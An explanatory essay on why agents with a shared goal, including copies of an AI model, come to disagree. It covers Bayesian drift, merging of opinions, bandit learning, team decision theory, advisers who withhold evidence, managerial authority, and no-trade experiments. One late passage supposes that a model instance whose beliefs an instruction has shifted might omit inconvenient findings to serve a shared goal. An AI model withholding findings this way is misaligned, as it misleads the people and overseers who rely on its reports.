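John Pittard described a disagreement of this kind in *When Beauties Disagree* (2015), and the post *Sleeping Beauty: Is Disagreement While Sharing All Information Possible in Anthropic Problems?* gives a version with duplicates. Anna goes to sleep in one of two identical rooms, and the experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, nothing happens; if it lands tails, the experimenter puts a perfect copy of her, memories included, in the other room. The next morning, Ben picks a room at random and finds Anna or a copy of her inside.

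The chance of Ben finding an occupied room was 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, so finding one lowers his probability for heads to (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1), or 1/3. If Anna is a halfer, she gave heads a probability of 1/2 when she woke. She thinks Ben had a 1/2 chance of choosing her room whichever way the coin landed, so meeting him doesn't change her probability. They can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. If she is a thirder, her probability was 1/3 from the start, and they agree.

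The post defends the halfer. If Ben repeats the experiment many times, he will find someone in about three-quarters of the rooms he enters, and a third of those meetings will follow heads. If Anna repeats it, each time as whichever person she woke up as, about half her wakings and half her meetings with Ben will follow heads. On this view, Ben has learned that there is someone in the room he chose, while Anna has learned that he chose *her* room. She can't pass this on, because saying "it's me" wouldn't help Ben distinguish her from her copy. If so, Aumann's theorem isn't violated, since Anna and Ben are conditioning on different information.

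A commenter took the disagreement as a reason to reject the halfer's answer instead, and added a second argument, which he attributed to the philosopher Cian Dorr. It alters the version with the drug. If the coin lands heads, Sleeping Beauty goes home after her only waking, makes her bedroom look like the laboratory, leaves herself a note saying that she isn't in the experiment, and takes the drug again. She now wakes twice whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the four wakings seem equally likely. If she wakes and finds no note, she can rule out one of the two that follow heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. The post's author replied that this assumes the altered experiment is equivalent to the original, which halfers deny. *Sleeping Beauty* (Ackermans, 2024) offers a new argument for 1/3 that is meant to avoid all the usual replies, but the two sides have disagreed for more than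 twenty years.

Some apparent disagreements between copies are easier to dismiss. If Anna and her duplicate each give a probability of 1/2 to "I am the original", they are judging different events, because "I" refers to a different person in each case, and both can be right. Ben and the halfer, however, disagree about the same event, which is how a coin landed.

This matters if Anna has to act on her probability, but identical goals help here, unlike with the order of reading. Suppose that whenever she and Ben meet, someone offers her a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. In 400 rounds, Ben meets someone about 100 times after heads and 200 after tails. If whoever he meets always buys, the tickets cost $120 and return $100. But if we follow one Anna through the same rounds, as the post does, she meets him about 100 times after heads and 100 after tails. She pays $80 and gets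 back $100, while her duplicates spend the other $40 on tickets that all lose.

If Anna cares only about her own money, she should therefore buy the ticket. But if she wants what Ben wants, she also has to count her duplicates' losses, so she should refuse it whichever probability she thinks is correct.

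## How fast identical learners drift apart and whether evidence reunites them

Even if two instances share a prior and update on it correctly, their beliefs will diverge once they work separately, because each sees different evidence. But evidence also moves both of them towards the truth, and so towards each other. In the simplest model of learning, we can calculate exactly how far apart their beliefs are at any moment.

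### The drift curve

Anna and Ben run two branches of a shop and want to know how much more the average customer will spend with a new layout. Both start with a normal prior for this effect, with mean zero and variance τ². Each then privately observes n customers, whose extra spending is the true effect plus random noise with variance σ². The ratio r = nτ²/σ² measures the weight of the evidence relative to the prior. By Bayes' rule, each person's estimate is the average they observed multiplied by r/(1 + r).

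Both averages contain the same true effect, so it cancels when we subtract one estimate from the other. Only the random variation in the two averages is left, and the variance of that difference is 2σ²/n. It follows that

variance of the gap = (r/(1 + r))² × 2σ²/n = 2τ²r/(1 + r)².

The table gives the results for τ = $1 and σ = $10. The last two columns are standard deviations.

| Customers each | r | Variance of the gap | Typical gap | Uncertainty of each estimate |
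|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.165 | $0.41 | $0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | $0.71 | $0.71 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.165 | $0.41 | $0.30 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.020 | $0.14 | $0.10 |

The variance of the gap peaks at τ²/2, when r = 1. Early on, neither learner has learned enough to move far from the prior, and later the random variation averages out. Noisier evidence delays the peak but doesn't raise it. If σ were $100, Anna and Ben would still be drifting apart after 9,000 customers each.

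The gap is the same size after 10 customers as after 1,000, but it matters more after 1,000. Anna and Ben both know their estimates are little better than guesses after 10 customers. By 1,000, each estimate is uncertain by only 30 cents, and the two typically differ by 41 cents. Neither has made a mistake, since two independent estimates typically differ by more than the error in either one. But if the right decision depends on a few cents, they may now make opposite decisions with some confidence.

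They can close the gap at any time by exchanging their averages and the number of customers each average is based on. If they do this after 100 customers each, each has evidence from 200, and the variance of their shared distribution falls to 1/3. If they then separate again, the new gap peaks at a variance of 1/6, after another 300 customers each. Copies that pool their evidence regularly can therefore meet less and less often. Observing the same new evidence closes the gap much more slowly. If Anna and Ben don't share the evidence from their first 100 customers each, and then observe the same customers, they need 200 shared customers to halve the gap.

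All this assumes that the true effect stays fixed. If it instead takes a small random step, with standard deviation s, between one customer and the next, old observations go out of date and each person has to rely mainly on roughly the last σ/s customers. The random variation then never fully averages out, so the gap never closes. When s is much smaller than σ, the variance of the gap settles at about σs. For steps of one cent, this is 0.10. For steps of ten cents, it is 1.0, twice the maximum with a fixed effect. Copies that track something changeable, such as a market or a code base under constant revision, would stay apart for as long as they worked separately.

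### Merging through shared evidence

The drift curve describes people with the same prior and different evidence. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied the reverse case, in which people start with different priors but observe the same endless stream of data. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarised their result as "all rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

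Here, two people are "not too opinionated" if neither gives zero probability to anything about the data stream to which the other gives positive probability. Both are then certain that, for any margin you choose, there will come a point after which their probabilities for every future event, however complicated, differ by less than that margin.

The proof tracks the probability that Anna gave in advance to the data so far, divided by the probability that Ben gave to it. This ratio shows whose predictions have been better. Under the condition, it settles at some positive, finite value. If they still disagreed substantially about what was coming, the next stretch of data would be likely to change the ratio again. So once it has settled, their predictions must be nearly the same.

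Merging can be slow. In an example from *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in QuantEcon's online economics course, two people watch tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, one gives the next toss an 11% chance of heads and the other gives it 89%. After 600 tosses, their estimates for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But they still differ by 23 percentage points on whether the long-run share of heads will be above about 64%, which is their largest disagreement about any event in the whole future sequence. This gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many tosses.

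If the condition fails, more data may not help. If one person is certain that the chance of heads is 30% and another is certain that it is 75%, each will attribute every discrepancy to luck, however much data they see. The condition can also fail on one side only. Suppose Ben thinks that the chance of heads could be anything, while Anna has ruled out anything above 1/2. If the chance is below 1/2, their beliefs merge. If it is above 1/2, Ben becomes certain that it is, while Anna remains certain that it is not.

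Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that, under a slightly weaker condition than Blackwell and Dubins's, an agent must be certain that it and another agent will either reach consensus or polarize. According to Miller and Sanchirico in *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*, assuming Blackwell and Dubins's condition amounts to assuming that opinions merge. If so, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem gives little reason to expect merging among people whose priors we know nothing about.

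Copies with a common prior are in a better position because they start by ruling out the same possibilities. They can lose this advantage if an instruction or document leads one of them to treat a claim as certain. If an instance's context says that the database is never at fault, and the instance takes this as certain, no number of error logs will change its belief, even if another instance concludes from the same logs that the database is at fault.

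Shared evidence can drive opinions apart at first, even when they will eventually merge. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party.

| | Candidate 1 (party X) | Candidate 2 (party X) | Candidate 3 (party Y) | Candidate 4 (party Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

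The first expert gives party X a 5/12 chance of winning and the second gives it 7/12. Then both learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert thinks party X has chosen its weaker candidate and lowers its chance to 1/3. The second thinks it has chosen the strongest candidate of all and raises its chance to 2/3. The gap has doubled, although both experts updated correctly on the same news. Two copies that had drifted apart while reading different polls could diverge further in the same way.

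### When the meaning of the evidence is uncertain

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about predictions of the data. People usually care about a hidden fact that the data is supposed to reveal, and Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that agents can agree in their predictions of the data and still disagree about that fact.

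Suppose Anna and Ben want to know whether a hillside contains gold, and both see the results of an endless series of tests on its rocks. Anna's prior for gold is 1/3 and Ben's is 2/3. She thinks 70% of the tests will be positive if there is gold and 30% if there isn't. He thinks the figures are 71% and 29%. Each also allows a tiny probability that the tests are worthless, in which case any share of positives is equally likely.

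If 70% of the tests turn out positive, Anna becomes sure that there is gold. Ben expected either 71% or 29%, and after enough tests he can no longer attribute the one-point difference to chance. He concludes that the tests are worthless and goes back to his prior of 2/3. If the share is 71%, Ben becomes sure and Anna goes back to her prior of 1/3. Whatever the share, at least one of them goes back to their prior, and their probabilities end up at least 1/3 apart.

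Each learner is almost certain in advance that it will learn the truth and that the other will not. Yet they disagree only about what the results mean, and they make the same predictions. After 70% of tests come back positive, both expect about 70% of future tests to be positive.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, in any standard model where people learn the truth and agree, adding a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about the signals can leave a substantial disagreement for ever. This can happen even if both people expect exactly the same frequencies. Only some kinds of uncertainty do this: in the paper's examples, agreement is fragile when the probability of a surprising frequency falls off slowly with its distance from the expected one, as in a Pareto distribution, but survives when the probability falls off as fast as in a normal distribution.

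More positive tests don't always make gold more likely, because too many can make an observer doubt the test itself. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a university president who is deciding on a promotion. The department chair has told her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it would impress her, and five would impress her more, but if the candidate had 2,000, she would begin to doubt what the chair had said about the journal.

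Early agreement doesn't guarantee lasting agreement either. After 100 tests, the observed share of positives is still uncertain by about five percentage points, so Anna and Ben can't tell 70% from 71%, and both become confident that there is gold. The small difference in their expectations starts to matter only after many thousands of tests. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, in general, when the uncertainty is small enough, beliefs become very close, stay close for a long time, and may then separate again.

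Two copies of a model could easily form slightly different views of how reliable a source is if one had caught it in an error and the other hadn't. If the copies have a common prior, they can remedy this by showing each other the private evidence behind their views, a remedy that people with different priors lack.

### Choices that cut off the evidence

So far, Anna and Ben have kept receiving evidence whatever they believed. In practice, people's beliefs affect what they try, which determines what they learn. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied sellers who don't know how many customers will pay each of two prices and can learn about a price only by charging it. They are like a gambler facing two slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds, who learns about a machine only by playing it. Rothschild showed that identical sellers with identical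 priors can settle permanently on different prices, because each stops testing the price it thinks is worse.

The following example is our own. Two sellers each know that their old price earns $1 per customer on average. They could charge $2 instead, which either 60% or 40% of customers would pay. Both sellers start with a probability of 0.6 that the figure is 60%. Each charges $2 as long as it looks at least as profitable as the old price, which requires that probability to be at least 0.5. Every sale at $2 multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and every refusal divides them by 1.5. A seller therefore returns to the old price once refusals exceed sales by two.

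Suppose that 60% of customers would pay $2, so the new price is better. The chance that refusals will ever exceed sales by two is (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. A seller who reaches that point believes the new price has a 0.4 probability of being better and goes back to the old one. That belief then never changes, because the seller gets no more evidence. A seller who never reaches that point becomes practically certain that the new price is better. The chance that two sellers who don't communicate end up charging different prices is 2 × 4/9 × 5/9, or about 49%.

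These sellers are impatient and consider only the revenue from the next customer. Rothschild's sellers also value information they could use later, so they experiment longer, but even the best strategy leaves some chance of settling on the wrong price. If our sellers abandoned the better price only when refusals exceeded sales by six, each would do so 9% of the time, and they would end up with different prices 16% of the time.

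The drift curve falls only because both learners keep observing. Here, one has stopped, so the gap is permanent. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in games, where players can keep different beliefs about moves that nobody makes, so superstitions can persist however long they play.

The sellers keep charging different prices only if neither watches the other. If the one who gave up noticed that the other was still charging $2 after a thousand customers, he should conclude that it was working. In our example, sharing results as they come in keeps their prices the same, but it also means that if one gives up, so does the other. The chance that both abandon the better price is then 4/9, or 44%. If they work separately, it is only (4/9)², or 20%. In the other 80% of cases, at least one of the separate sellers keeps testing, and if they compare records much later, both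 will end up with the better price. Until then, a seller who has given up loses 20 cents per customer.

### Simulated communities of scientists

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found this effect in larger groups. His paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009) begins with the history of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients mistakenly found no bacteria, and most researchers turned to stomach acid as the explanation. The bacterial theory made little progress until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it.

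In Zollman's simulations, each scientist chooses between two methods with unknown success rates. In each round, the scientists use whichever method they think is better, then update by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. They all want the truth and report honestly. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group reached consensus sooner but was more likely to settle on the worse method, because a run of bad luck with the better one led everyone to abandon it at once. When each scientist saw only a few colleagues' results, someone was more likely to keep testing it.

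Strong initial opinions can have the same benefit, since a stubborn scientist takes longer to give up. But when Zollman combined sparse connections with extreme priors, the group disagreed indefinitely instead of converging on the truth. He concluded that a community needs to stay diverse long enough to test its options properly, and then reach agreement.

The benefit of sparse communication is less certain. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) repeated the simulations over a wider range of conditions and found the advantage mainly in hard problems, where the group is small, each round produces little data, and the two methods are nearly as good as each other. Our sellers fit this pattern. If they give up after two excess refusals, working separately makes them 25 percentage points less likely to both abandon the better price. If they hold out for six, the reduction is only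 8 points. Real communities rarely know how hard their problem is, so they can't use the simulations to decide how many connections to have. The benefit of some temporary diversity was more robust.

*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the mechanisms that create diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that works. A funding body can avoid this trade-off by assigning topics, so that scientists share everything but still work on different things. Someone running a thousand instances of a model could easily do the same by telling a few of them to keep testing the option the rest have dropped. If one of our sellers had orders to keep charging $2 whatever happened, and reported every sale, both would eventually learn which price was better.

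This works only if the others believe the reports. In *Scientific Polarization* (2018), Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall simulate scientists who choose between two methods and share results much as Zollman's do, but who place less trust in evidence from colleagues whose beliefs are further from their own. A parameter m sets how quickly trust declines. With m = 2, a scientist ignores anyone whose probability that the new method is better differs from their own by 0.5 or more.

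Many of these communities split permanently. One group became nearly certain, correctly, that the new method was better. The other kept to the old method and so produced no evidence about the new one. It also didn't trust the only people who could have supplied that evidence, because their opinions were now too different from its own. Splits were more common when trust declined faster. Splits can't last if m is 1 or less, because even the most distant colleague still has some influence.

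The scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's model want the truth and never lie, so distrust alone can sustain the split. Instances that know they have the same weights have less reason to distrust each other than people do. But an instance that finds a surprising report in its context can't always tell whether a copy wrote it, or whether the copy had bad information. If it judges the report by how well it fits what it already believes, it will behave like the scientists in the second group.

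## How different beliefs produce conflicting actions under a shared goal

Differences between two agents' estimates do no harm until the agents have to act, and how much harm they do then depends on what happens if the agents' actions don't match. *Team theory* studies this problem for agents who share one payoff. The economists Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak worked out its mathematics in *Team Decision Problems*, a 1955 discussion paper that a statistics journal published in 1962, and developed the theory at length in their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972).

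*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes a team problem as one in which each agent makes its own observation and chooses an action based on it. The team shares a single loss that depends on the true state and everyone's actions. The task is to find, before anyone observes anything, the best rules for turning observations into actions. Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) includes the choice of what each member should observe. Team members have common beliefs and interests, so they differ only in their information.

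### When good information makes things worse

Suppose the hiker is equally likely to be in the north or south valley, and Anna and Ben must each choose a valley without talking. Each has a private clue that points to the right valley 70% of the time, and the clues' errors are independent. It takes two people to bring the hiker out. The team gets 10 if both choose the right valley and 0 if both choose the wrong one. If they split up, whoever finds him gets hurt trying to carry him alone, and the team gets −5.

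If both follow their clues, they are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and in different valleys with probability 0.42. The expected payoff is

0.49 × 10 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.42 × (−5) = 2.8.

If they had agreed in advance to go north whatever they found, their expected value would be 0.5 × 10 = 5. So they do much better by ignoring two good clues than by acting on them.

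A clue raises each person's accuracy from 50% to 70%, but the chance that both are right falls slightly, from 50% to 49%. The clues mainly turn shared mistakes, which have a payoff of 0, into mismatches, which have a payoff of −5. If clues are right with probability q, the expected payoff from following them is 10q² − 10q(1 − q), which exceeds 5 only if q is above about 0.81.

Anna can't fix this by reasoning carefully on her own. If she expects Ben to follow his clue, she expects 2.8 from following hers and −0.8 from going against it, so she should follow it, and Ben should follow his for the same reason. The plan to go north is also stable, but they can reach it only by planning together. *Motives and implementation* describes a more general problem of this kind, in which experts with noisy signals advise on a public decision. If they care only about getting the decision right, every procedure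 for collecting their opinions has an equilibrium that doesn't produce the best decision. If each also wants his own recommendation accepted, there is a procedure whose only equilibrium produces the best decision.

Anna and Ben do better if they can talk. When their clues agree, they go where both point. When the clues conflict, they cancel out, and either valley will do as long as both choose the same one. This gives 4.9 + 0.42 × 5, or 7. They also get 7 if Ben goes wherever Anna's clue points. His clue adds nothing because it can at most cancel hers.

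Sharing clues works better than deferring to one person when clues vary in quality. Suppose half of all clues are right 90% of the time and half are no better than chance, and each person knows which kind they have. Deferring to Anna still gives an expected payoff of 7. If the two people compare clues and follow the better one, they have at least one good clue 75% of the time, and their expected payoff rises to 8.

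The rules differ much more in a large group. The table includes a version with 21 agents, who get 10 if all choose correctly, 0 if all choose wrongly, and −5 otherwise.

| Rule | 2 agents | 21 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own clue | 2.8 | −4.99 |
| All go north | 5 | 5 |
| All follow one agent's clue | 7 | 7 |
| All share clues and follow the majority | 7 | 9.74 |

Instances of one model might coordinate better without talking than agents with independent clues, because they may make the same mistakes. If two agents receive the same clue with probability c, and independent clues otherwise, following their clues gives an expected payoff of 2.8 + 4.2c. This is higher than the fixed plan's payoff once c is above about 0.52, even though neither agent is more accurate.

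### When it helps to differ

Mismatches aren't always harmful. If Anna and Ben were doing separate jobs, each worth 5 when done correctly, a mismatch would yield 5. If either of them could rescue the hiker alone, it would yield 10.

| Rule | Mismatch pays −5 | Mismatch pays 5 | Mismatch pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own clue | 2.8 | 7 | 9.1 |
| Both go north | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both follow Anna's clue | 7 | 7 | 7 |
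| One goes north, one south | −5 | 5 | 10 |

When people have separate jobs, no rule does better than letting each person follow their own clue, so their differences are harmless. When one rescuer is enough, the two should split up deliberately, and they would do worse if they always acted on the same belief. Splitting up also keeps evidence coming in about both options. The two sellers in the last section lost that evidence when one of them gave up on the better price.

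Many choices are a matter of degree, which allows a compromise. Suppose the managers of two branches of a shop each set a price for the same product, and each has a private survey that is as informative as their shared prior. If only their own branch mattered, each would move halfway from the prior to the price their survey suggests. But if the cost is the sum of the squared errors of the two prices, plus three times the squared difference between them, the best rule moves each price only a fifth of the way. Each manager still believes that the halfway price is the best guess of the right price, but acts more cautiously because the other manager can't see the survey.

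*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* credits Radner with the general result that proportional rules like this are optimal when the uncertainty is normally distributed and the cost is quadratic. It also reports a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that team problems in general are NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can find the best rules for every team.

### When shared evidence doesn't settle the question

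Now suppose their priors differ: Anna initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to the north, and Ben assigns 0.9 to the south. The strongest evidence against Anna's view, two southern clues, would lower her odds for the north from 9:1 to about 1.7:1, so she would still prefer the north. Likewise, Ben would prefer the south even after two northern clues. If each acts on their own posterior, they split up and get −5 every time, even if they share all their evidence honestly.

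Before seeing any clues, Anna expects 9 if she and Ben both go north, 1 if they both go south, and −5 if they separate. Ben's figures for the two valleys are reversed. Each would rather give way than split up, but would prefer that the other give way. So although they want the same outcome, they face the same kind of problem as two people with partly opposed interests. Tossing a coin to choose the valley is worth 5 to both of them. Putting Anna in charge is worth 9 by her prior and 1 by Ben's, and they can't tell from their evidence which figure to use.

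### An adviser with a different opinion

People who disagree in this way also have a reason to withhold some of what they find. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser and a decision maker who would choose the same action if they knew the facts. They have different priors, and both know it. The adviser decides how much of his own effort to put into looking for evidence. He can't forge evidence, but he can pretend he found none.

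Suppose Anna has to decide where along a trail to send the helicopter, and both she and Ben want to minimise the expected square of its distance from the hiker. Anna thinks the hiker is most likely at the hut, while Ben thinks he is most likely 4 km uphill from it. Both priors have a standard deviation of 4 km. Any clue Ben finds is as precise as these priors, so each would move their estimate halfway towards the spot it indicates. If that spot is 5 km below the hut, Anna would choose 2.5 km below and Ben would choose 0.5 km below. They would still disagree by 2 km, down from 4 km before the clue.

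Anna knows Ben could hide a clue, so she doesn't stay at the hut when he reports nothing. If she thinks he had an even chance of finding a clue, she goes to a point about 0.6 km below the hut, according to the model's equations. This is almost exactly where Ben wants her, so he says nothing. He would hide any clue pointing to a spot between about 1.2 and 9.2 km below the hut. If a clue points further down than that, he reports it, because he would rather Anna went a little too far down than stayed near the hut.

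Che and Kartik call Anna's move away from Ben's opinion the *prejudicial effect*. The move is a rational response to what he might be hiding, but it hurts him even when he has found nothing.

Ben also has more reason to search than someone who agrees with Anna. Suppose first that she sees whatever he finds. By his prior, a clue reduces their expected loss by 20 (in square kilometres). Of this, 8 comes from knowing more about where the hiker is, and 12 comes from moving Anna towards what he considers the right place. An adviser with her opinion would gain only the 8. If Ben's clue is private, finding one is worth at least another 5 to him, because showing it to Anna removes her suspicion. (Anna doesn't expect to be the one who moves. By her prior, new evidence should on average leave her at the hut and bring Ben closer to her.)

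The decision maker therefore has to choose between an adviser who looks harder and one who tells her more. Che and Kartik proved that if the chance of finding evidence were fixed, she should choose an adviser who agrees with her. When that chance depends on the adviser's effort, an adviser with a slightly different opinion is always better, because the loss from withholding is negligible compared with the gain from extra effort. They also found that she shouldn't let him make the decision. If Ben could send the helicopter 4 km uphill without convincing anyone, his gain from finding a clue would fall from 20 to 8.

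Nobody could tell from Ben's disclosures that he wants the same thing as Anna. Another adviser might share Anna's prior but want the helicopter to land 2 km uphill of the hiker, because he owns a lodge there. If he is as likely as Ben to find a clue, he hides exactly the same clues. The two differ in how hard they try to find clues. When the evidence is public, the lodge owner gains only 8 from it, because he has no reason to expect it to move Anna his way.

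The case for choosing an adviser who disagrees depends on a conflict of interest in the model. The effort of searching falls on Ben alone, so an adviser who agreed with Anna would search less than she would like. If both of them weighed that effort in the same way, an adviser who agreed with her would already search as much as she wanted, and a difference of opinion could only hurt, because the adviser would still withhold evidence. Che and Kartik offer only slight empirical support. In a simple regression, they find that majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more judges dissent, but harder cases could produce the same pattern.

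Two instances that share a prior and treat each other's contexts purely as evidence have no such reason to hide anything. But if an instruction has shifted one instance's beliefs without giving it evidence, that instance is in Ben's position and might leave out inconvenient findings to serve their shared goal.

### Giving orders to someone who disagrees

If splitting up scores −5, Ben will follow Anna without being ordered to once he hears that she has left for the north, because even searching the wrong place together is better than splitting up. If splitting up scores 5, he expects 1 from following her and 5 from going south alone. Anna would prefer a joint search in the north, from which she expects 9 rather than 5, but she would have to make him follow.

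Van den Steen (2008), in *Authority versus Persuasion*, considers a manager and an employee who both gain if a project succeeds. They openly disagree about which of two approaches is right. Neither has private information, so neither learns anything from the other's opinion. The manager can gather new evidence to try to convince the employee, impose a penalty for disobedience, or do both.

Suppose Anna favours X, while Ben gives Y a probability of 0.7. One decision is his, and making it correctly adds 0.5 to the chance of success, which he values at 1. By his own beliefs, choosing X costs him 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.2, so he obeys if the penalty for disobedience is at least that large. In general, the penalty must be at least

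αγ(2ν − 1),

where α is the importance of the decision, γ is how much the employee values success, and ν is his confidence in his own view. If Ben cared twice as much about success, Anna would need twice the penalty. A stronger commitment to the shared goal therefore makes him harder to command. This fits the theory in *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm* (2010), where Van den Steen argues that firms give managers authority partly by making employees' rewards depend only weakly on results.

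Ben may obey Anna without working hard. In the 2008 model, the rest of the project depends on Anna's decision and Ben's effort, and his work is useful only if her decision is right. With these numbers, his effort equals the probability he gives X, which is 0.3. Suppose Anna gathers evidence that is right 80% of the time. If it favours X, his probability for X rises to 0.63, so he follows her willingly and works twice as hard. If it favours Y, his probability for X falls to 0.10, so he does very little work and would obey only under a penalty of about 0.4. If the penalty is 0.25, he disobeys, although he would have obeyed if she had not tried to persuade him.

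They also disagree about whether the attempt is worthwhile. If Anna is 90% sure of X, she expects the attempt to raise Ben's effort from 0.30 to 0.49 on average. Ben expects no change on average, because his expected posterior equals his current probability. Van den Steen found that managers should rely more on persuasion when effort matters more. Persuasion and authority reinforce each other when authority is too weak to secure obedience alone, but each makes the other less worthwhile when authority is strong enough.

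Managers can also let employees decide. Van den Steen's *The Limits of Authority* (2007) shows that employees then work harder to carry out the plan, because they think their own decisions are better, but coordination gets worse. Che and Kartik found that handing over the decision reduces effort, which is compatible with Van den Steen's result because they studied the effort people put into finding evidence, and people look harder for evidence when they have to convince someone else.

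In the 2007 model, managers actively enforce their decisions only when the need for coordination is moderate. This may be because someone like Ben will follow without an order if a mismatch is bad enough, and forcing him isn't worth the trouble if the mismatch does little harm.

### What each remedy costs

This table shows the payoffs for two agents in the original game, where a mismatch has a payoff of −5. In the case with different priors, Anna and Ben start by assigning probability 0.9 to opposite valleys.

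| Remedy | With a common prior | With different priors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 5 | 5 by both priors if a coin toss picks the valley | Wastes all the evidence |
| Deference to one agent | 7 | 9 by the leader's prior, 1 by the follower's | Wastes the follower's evidence and spreads the leader's mistakes |
| Shared evidence | 7, and more with varied clues or more agents | −5 if the evidence is too weak to change either mind | Messages, and withholding when priors differ |
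| Authority | Unnecessary | Secures matching actions when a follower would otherwise refuse | Enforcement, and less effort from people who think the plan is wrong |

A fixed plan needs no messages once everyone has it. Deference needs at least one, unless the follower can see what the leader does, but it still works quite well when some messages fail. If Anna always follows her clue, and Ben follows his own when her message doesn't arrive, their payoff is 7 − 4.2f, where f is the proportion of messages that fail. Deference therefore beats the fixed plan as long as fewer than about 48% fail. Sharing evidence takes longer, for the reasons in the section on message costs, but it is the only one of the three methods that improves as the group grows.

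The remedies can be combined, though the order matters. Anna and Ben could share their evidence first and then let one of them decide whatever remains in dispute. This is safe in the original game because whoever loses the argument still prefers matching to splitting up. It is risky in Van den Steen's model because the evidence can make the employee unwilling to accept an order he would have obeyed before seeing it. In that case, the manager and employee should settle who decides before they look at the evidence, and the penalty for disobedience must be large enough that the employee still obeys afterwards.

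Another remedy is to make beliefs similar in advance. Van den Steen describes a strong shared culture as one costly way for a firm to get both effort and coordination. Someone running many instances of a model could go further and copy one context into all of them. If 21 instances with the same context always reached the same conclusion, they would never split up. But they would have only one clue between them, so their expected result would be 7, compared with 9.74 if they had 21 separate clues and shared them properly.

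## Experiments with people who exchange estimates

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give people a common prior and see whether they reason as the theory requires. *Public and private information* (McKelvey and Page, 1990) tested whether people can pool what they know by watching a public statistic. Each participant received private information and acted on it. The experimenters then published a figure summarising everyone's actions, and the participants acted again. Perfect Bayesians would repeat this until they had common knowledge of an answer that used all the private information.

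An example of our own shows how much reasoning this takes. An urn is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. Nine people each draw one ball in private, put it back, and report the probability that the urn is mostly red. Those who draw red say 0.67 and those who draw blue say 0.33. If six draw red and three draw blue, the average report is 0.56. A Bayesian can infer from this average that six people drew red. Red was drawn three more times than blue, and each extra red draw doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, so the odds are 8 to 1. All nine people should now say 0.89, although none said more than 0.67 before.

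McKelvey and Page found that the Bayesian model roughly predicted what people did. Participants learned something from the public statistic, but they used it less efficiently than perfect Bayesians would, and they pooled only part of their information. (Anyone relying on the paper's exact figures should also read the two-page note by Hanson (1996), *Correction to McKelvey and Page*.)

A shortfall like this can have two causes. Suppose Anna drew a red ball, saw the average of 0.56 and then said 0.80 instead of 0.89. She may not have worked out what the average implies. Or she may doubt the other reports, since 0.80 is the correct answer if each of the other eight had a one in two chance of reporting at random. Practice with the arithmetic would help only in the first case. In the second, Anna needs evidence that the others reason well.

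### Trades that should never happen

Trading experiments show the first kind of failure more clearly. In *No Trade* (2007), Carrillo and Palfrey had 86 Princeton students play 20 rounds, with a random partner each time. In each pair, one student was the seller of an asset and the other a possible buyer. Each privately saw a number drawn at random from 0 to 100. The asset's value to both students was the average, the smaller or the larger of the two numbers, depending on the session. An experimenter read the rules aloud, and everyone had to pass a quiz on them before playing.

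Whatever one side gained from a trade, the other lost, so rational players should never trade. The students often did.

| Value of the asset | Trades when the seller set a price | Trades when both named a price at once |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two numbers | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Smaller number | 24.2% | 16.7% |
| Larger number | 30.8% | 21.7% |

The published version, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011), gives a slightly higher range, from 19% to 35%.

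Sellers usually lost by trading. Suppose the asset is worth the average of the two traders' numbers, and Anna, the seller, has the number 60. Ben's number is 50 on average, so she values the asset at 55 and is willing to sell it for 60. If Ben reasons in the same way about her number, he accepts only when his own is at least 70. Buyers who accept therefore have an average number of 85, so the asset is worth 72.5 on average and Anna loses an average of 12.5. In the sessions of this kind where the seller set the price, sellers would have gained 13.9 points a round if every buyer had accepted, but they lost 4.6 on the trades that took place.

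Carrillo and Palfrey explain this with a model called *cursed equilibrium*, in which people treat others' actions as unrelated to what those people know, and so skip the inference that Aumann's dialogue depends on. The model fits reasonably well in the sessions where sellers set the price. The students hardly improved over 20 rounds, even though they played both roles and learned their partner's number after every round.

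In other experiments, the amount of betting varied with the design. In an early one by Doron Sonsino and colleagues, people bet often and stopped only slowly. Søvik (2009), in *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning*, used a similar game with higher stakes and asked players to state in advance what they would do in each situation. Players bet much less, but it is hard to say which of the two changes reduced betting. Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues (2015), in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, report high rates of betting even in games where betting loses players money overall.

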